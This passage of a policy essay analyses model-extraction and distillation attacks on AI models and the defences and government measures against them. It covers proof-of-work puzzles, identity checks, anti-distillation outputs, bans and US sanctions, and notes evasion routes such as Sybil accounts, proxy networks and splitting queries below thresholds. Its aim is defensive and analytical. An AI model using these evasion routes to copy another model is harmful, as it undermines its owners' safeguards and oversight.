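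For a language model, the closest equivalent is to hide the reasoning behind a reply. This removes valuable training data, but customers can no longer check how the model reached its answer. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a further measure, "preserved thinking", which Anthropic introduced in October. It prevents users from modifying the conversation history, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract. Developers who edit conversations for ordinary reasons, such as testing a product, presumably face the same restriction.

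### Making each answer cost computing time

Dziedzic and colleagues leave the answers unchanged but make users solve a puzzle before they can read them. Such a puzzle is called a *proof of work*. Its difficulty depends on how much the user seems to have learned about the model so far:

1. The owner trains a group of "teacher" models on the victim's training data in advance. When a query arrives, the teachers vote on its class.
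2. If the teachers disagree, the answer reveals more about the training data. The system adds this "privacy cost" to the user's running total.
3. The server sends the user a random string and a number $k$, which rises with the total.
4. The user's computer searches for an ending that, added to the string, gives a hash starting with $k$ zero bits. It can only guess, and needs $2^k$ attempts on average.
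5. The server checks the solution with a single hash and releases the victim's answer.

The privacy cost comes from differential privacy and depends on how easily random noise could change the winner of the vote. With two classes, the probability that it does is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{erfc}\!\left(\frac{n_1 - n_2}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the two vote counts, $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, and erfc is a standard function for the tail of a bell curve. Suppose there are 100 teachers and $\sigma$ is 10. If they vote 95 to 5, the probability is about one in 10 billion, and the query costs almost nothing. If they vote 55 to 45, it is 24%, and the query is expensive.

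Each extra zero bit that a puzzle requires doubles the work, so about seven more make it 100 times as hard. Dziedzic and colleagues report that the privacy loss from attackers' queries rose up to seven times as fast as that from legitimate users' queries. When puzzle difficulty was tied to this loss, attackers needed up to 100 times as much computing effort, while legitimate users needed up to twice as much.

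The simulated legitimate users sent in-distribution pictures that the victim model was not trained on. An attacker with public pictures from the same domain can send very similar queries, so the teachers' predictions should agree on those too and the puzzles should stay fairly easy. The system also has to recognise each user, because a new account starts with a total of zero and an attacker with enough Sybil accounts would never reach the hard puzzles.

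Even a 100-fold increase may be too small to matter. If every puzzle took a minute, 100,000 queries would take about 1,670 hours of processor time. At five cents an hour for one processor, that would cost about $83, and an attacker with 100 processors would finish in 17 hours. Puzzles could deter a student or slow an attack enough for a monitor to notice it, but they would barely affect the firm with $18 million at stake. A customer with an old phone might find even a doubled wait annoying.

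### Checking who the customer is

Identity checks make accounts more expensive and their owners easier to identify. Suppose a fraudulent account costs $5 without a check and $100 with one, because the extractor has to obtain documents or pay somebody to pose as a customer. The roughly 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported in February would then cost $2.4 million instead of $120,000, which would more than double the spending of the firm in the first example. An extractor who needs 500 accounts would pay only $50,000.

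The check can also raise the chance of identifying the extractor, unless the person who passes it works for a reseller or has no visible link to the extractor. It makes bans more effective too, because a banned user cannot return with just a new email address.

An identity check inconveniences most honest customers only once, but it is a greater burden on people who have no accepted documents, live in an unsupported country or have good reason to stay anonymous, such as journalists. The company also has to store sensitive records that a thief could steal. It could limit these burdens by checking only accounts that send many queries, but extractors would respond by sending fewer queries from each account.

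### Answers that teach badly

*Anti-distillation* methods alter a language model's replies so that they remain useful to a reader but are less useful for training. This lowers the benefit $B$ instead of raising the cost. Liu and colleagues tested three such methods in MEA-Bench. For each one, they trained surrogates on the original replies and on altered replies to the same 1,000 queries.

The results depended on the attack. Antidistillation sampling, which changes how the victim model chooses its words, weakened QEDKS, which writes its own questions, but had little effect on SeqKD, which sends ordinary prompts, or on SODA. The DOGe method also gave mixed results. Rewriting the victim's reasoning, known as trace rewriting, had more consistent but modest effects.

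In one of the more successful cases, the accuracy of the QEDKS surrogate fell from 63.3% to 59.8%. If that made the surrogate 10% less valuable to the firm in the first example, the firm's gain would fall from $20 million to $18 million, and the penalty needed to deter it would fall from $360 million to $320 million. The loss of value could be much larger if the surrogate has to beat a close competitor, or zero if it is still good enough for the firm's purposes.

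Liu and colleagues suggest that the attacks differ because they use the replies differently. A change that disrupts direct imitation may matter less to an attacker who only compares the victim's reply with the surrogate's, as in SODA. The owner doesn't know which method the attacker will use, and the attacker can try several on the same replies.

Honest customers also receive the altered replies. MEA-Bench measured the effect on surrogates but not on customers, so it does not show whether the surrogates' lost accuracy justifies any loss of quality for customers. Even a small distortion could be serious for a customer who reads the reasoning to check a medical or legal answer. An owner could alter only the replies to suspicious accounts, but would then depend again on the query monitor to identify them.

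### Bans and public naming

An extractor whose account is closed has to spend money and some time getting a new one. If new accounts are cheap, the main benefit of a ban is delay, which can still matter when companies release new models every few months. A ban within hours also leaves the extractor with far fewer replies than a ban after a month. Mistaken bans harm legitimate customers, particularly if their own products stop working while they appeal.

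Publicly accusing a company of extraction can drive away customers, investors or staff, even without a court case. The effect depends on whether people believe the accusation and disapprove of the conduct. In July, US officials accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model with stolen capabilities. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, while some praised the model's technical innovations. Moonshot has told Chinese media that the improvements came from changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

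Many Chinese researchers are also unlikely to fear being named, because they openly publish work that uses US models' answers as training data. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. They included a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba.

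### Sharing evidence between companies

An extractor banned by one company can move to another, so bans are more useful if companies share what they know. Suppose a proxy network uses four companies' models, and each company has an independent 50% chance of detecting it. The chance that at least one company detects it is $1 - 0.5^4$, or about 94%. If that company shares the network's payment details and IP addresses, the others can look for the same network.

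Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so AI companies have to be careful about sharing information on distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites a Bloomberg report from April that companies were sharing little because they were unsure what the law allowed. They already exchanged some information through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The article argues that sharing narrow security information would probably be legal, but that cautious company lawyers will limit it without clearer guidance. It recommends a joint statement from the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, like the one they issued on cybersecurity in 2014, followed by legal protection for such sharing.

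When companies share information about suspected extraction, they can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly flags a research group and the others trust its judgment, the group could lose access to every leading model at once. Companies can reduce this risk by sharing evidence instead of lists of banned customers, and by investigating before acting on it.

### What governments have done

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum called NSTM-4 on 23 April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called it the first major US response to the companies' complaints. The memorandum accuses foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. As Just Security summarises it, the administration promised to:

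- tell American AI companies about foreign campaigns, including who is behind them and which methods they use;
- help the companies coordinate their defences;
- develop best practices with industry for detecting and countering distillation;
- "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

None of the promises in the administration's memorandum penalizes extractors. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy institute memo, argues that the administration should add specific accountability mechanisms and address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. The administration's memorandum also named no companies, according to Defense One (2026), although the State Department reportedly told its diplomats the next day to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

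The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would give the executive branch 180 days to determine which foreign entities had carried out extraction attacks and who had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. The government would publish a list of attackers and decide whether to add them to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that American companies generally cannot supply with controlled technology without a licence. The president could also freeze attackers' property in the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*.

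Other measures have followed. The table gives their status in early December 2026, or the latest known before then.

| Measure | Effect on extractors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | Information sharing and best practices, no penalties | Issued in April |
| Presidential memorandum NSPM-11 | Orders agencies to protect leading models from foreign theft, including distillation | Signed in June |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Public list of attackers, possible export restrictions and sanctions | Approved by committee in April, still awaiting passage in mid-November |
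| Entity List designations over distillation | Loss of American technology | None by mid-October, though officials had threatened them |
| Bill for federal guidance on distillation attacks | Advice for American companies | Proposed in October |
| Commerce Department rule on overseas computing | Licences for large amounts of advanced computing that overseas data centres supply to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |
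| Three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment | Less access to advanced chips | Set for inclusion in the annual defence bill |

*Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* (The Next Web) describes NSPM-11, and *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes the October proposal. In early December, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to add the three chip bills to the defence package. The model theft bill was not one of them. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

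Government sanctions can reach an extractor that would ignore a private judgment. An Entity List designation restricts the extractor's American suppliers, so it takes effect even if the extractor never pays anything or appears in court. The government can also rely on classified evidence, but that makes it harder for outsiders to check whether it accused the right company.

The chance of punishment now depends on politics. The United States nearly blacklisted DeepSeek over its alleged help to China's military and intelligence services, but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to Collins (2026) in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for industrial-scale covert distillation. Just Security argues that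 being free to withhold sanctions gives the government leverage, because it can offer restraint in return for better behaviour. That offer has little value if the extractor doubts that the government would ever impose sanctions.

The computing rule raises costs, but it is a poor deterrent against extraction. It applies to companies headquartered in China whether or not they distil anyone's model, so a company gains nothing under the rule by stopping. A company that has already lost access to advanced chips also has less to fear from the Entity List. Scarce computing power may even make distillation more attractive. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that an American model can answer a difficult question once, and a Chinese team can then use the answer repeatedly in training.

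### China's response

American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official quoted in the Reuters investigation.

Beijing also encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, and in January eight Chinese government agencies published a policy package that supports it for industrial uses. These documents contain no instruction to distil American models. Some Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of training data, according to one person familiar with the discussions. The regulator did not respond to Reuters, and there is no sign that it has set a limit. A Chinese developer therefore has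 little reason to expect punishment at home.

### What happened to the campaigns

The public accusations in February did not stop the reported campaigns. Anthropic attributed over 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot that month and more than 23 million in September, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). The increase doesn't prove that Moonshot extracted more, because the two totals may cover different periods and Anthropic may have become better at finding Moonshot's accounts.

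Stronger safeguards seem to have had more effect. In November, Reuters reported that Moonshot had begun to distil models from Google and Meta because those from OpenAI and Anthropic had become harder to copy. A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work. Its rival Z.ai (Zhipu) missed its November target for a new flagship model, GLM-5.5, and one source blamed the delay partly on safeguards against distillation (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Reuters via The Business Times, 2026).

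This evidence is weak because it comes from unnamed people in a single report, which several outlets repeated. Moonshot, Google and Meta had not responded when Reuters published it. A company that has missed a deadline may also prefer to blame outside obstacles. Z.ai released another model, GLM-5.4, the same week and said it matched much larger ones.

If the report is right, the extractors lost time and changed targets but did not give up. They changed targets before any known court judgment or Entity List designation over distillation, so higher costs and lower yields are a more likely cause than penalties, though fear of future sanctions may have contributed. Anthropic's own figures for its new defences, mentioned earlier, also support this explanation.

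The move to Google and Meta also limits what one company can achieve alone. An extractor may prefer a slightly weaker model that is easy to copy. If a developer publishes its model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor their queries. Raising the cost of copying one model protects its owner but may do little to reduce extraction overall.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation would probably affect some Chinese laboratories sooner than limits on computing. Distilled replies are most useful in post-training, which refines an existing model's skills, so losing them delays intermediate releases. Limits on remote computing affect the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models. These limits will take longer to have their full effect because the US Commerce Department has given some overseas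 data centres until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission for services they already provide.

### The case against strict restrictions

Distillation is legal in itself, so a law or filter that treats it as suspicious would also affect people who have permission to distill a model or who only want to study how one behaves. For example, a university team testing a chatbot for political bias might send 200,000 nearly identical questions through several accounts, which a monitoring system could mistake for extraction.

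The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports action against large-scale extraction but argues that the House bill needs changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. Research on extraction is especially at risk of being discouraged. Liu and colleagues tested only models with public weights and deliberately avoided commercial services. That was responsible, but if all outside researchers do the same, the public will have to rely on companies' own figures for how well commercial defences work.

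Sanctions would also affect American businesses. Just Security notes that an Entity List designation would require cloud providers and model platforms to screen their customers more closely. Freezing a laboratory's property could create legal problems for American firms that have built products on its published models, even if those firms had no part in the extraction.

A rule could instead cover only large campaigns that use deception, such as false identities or hidden proxy networks, which would spare most researchers and customers. The team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University collected 5,000 answers, about 0.02% of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in September. But a volume threshold would miss small campaigns aimed at a single skill, and a firm could stay below it by splitting its purchases among independent brokers.

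How much restriction is justified also depends on how much extractors gain, which is disputed. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The House bill would require the government to investigate distillation's role in each laboratory's work, but it would also require the first decisions on penalties before anyone outside the government could check the findings.
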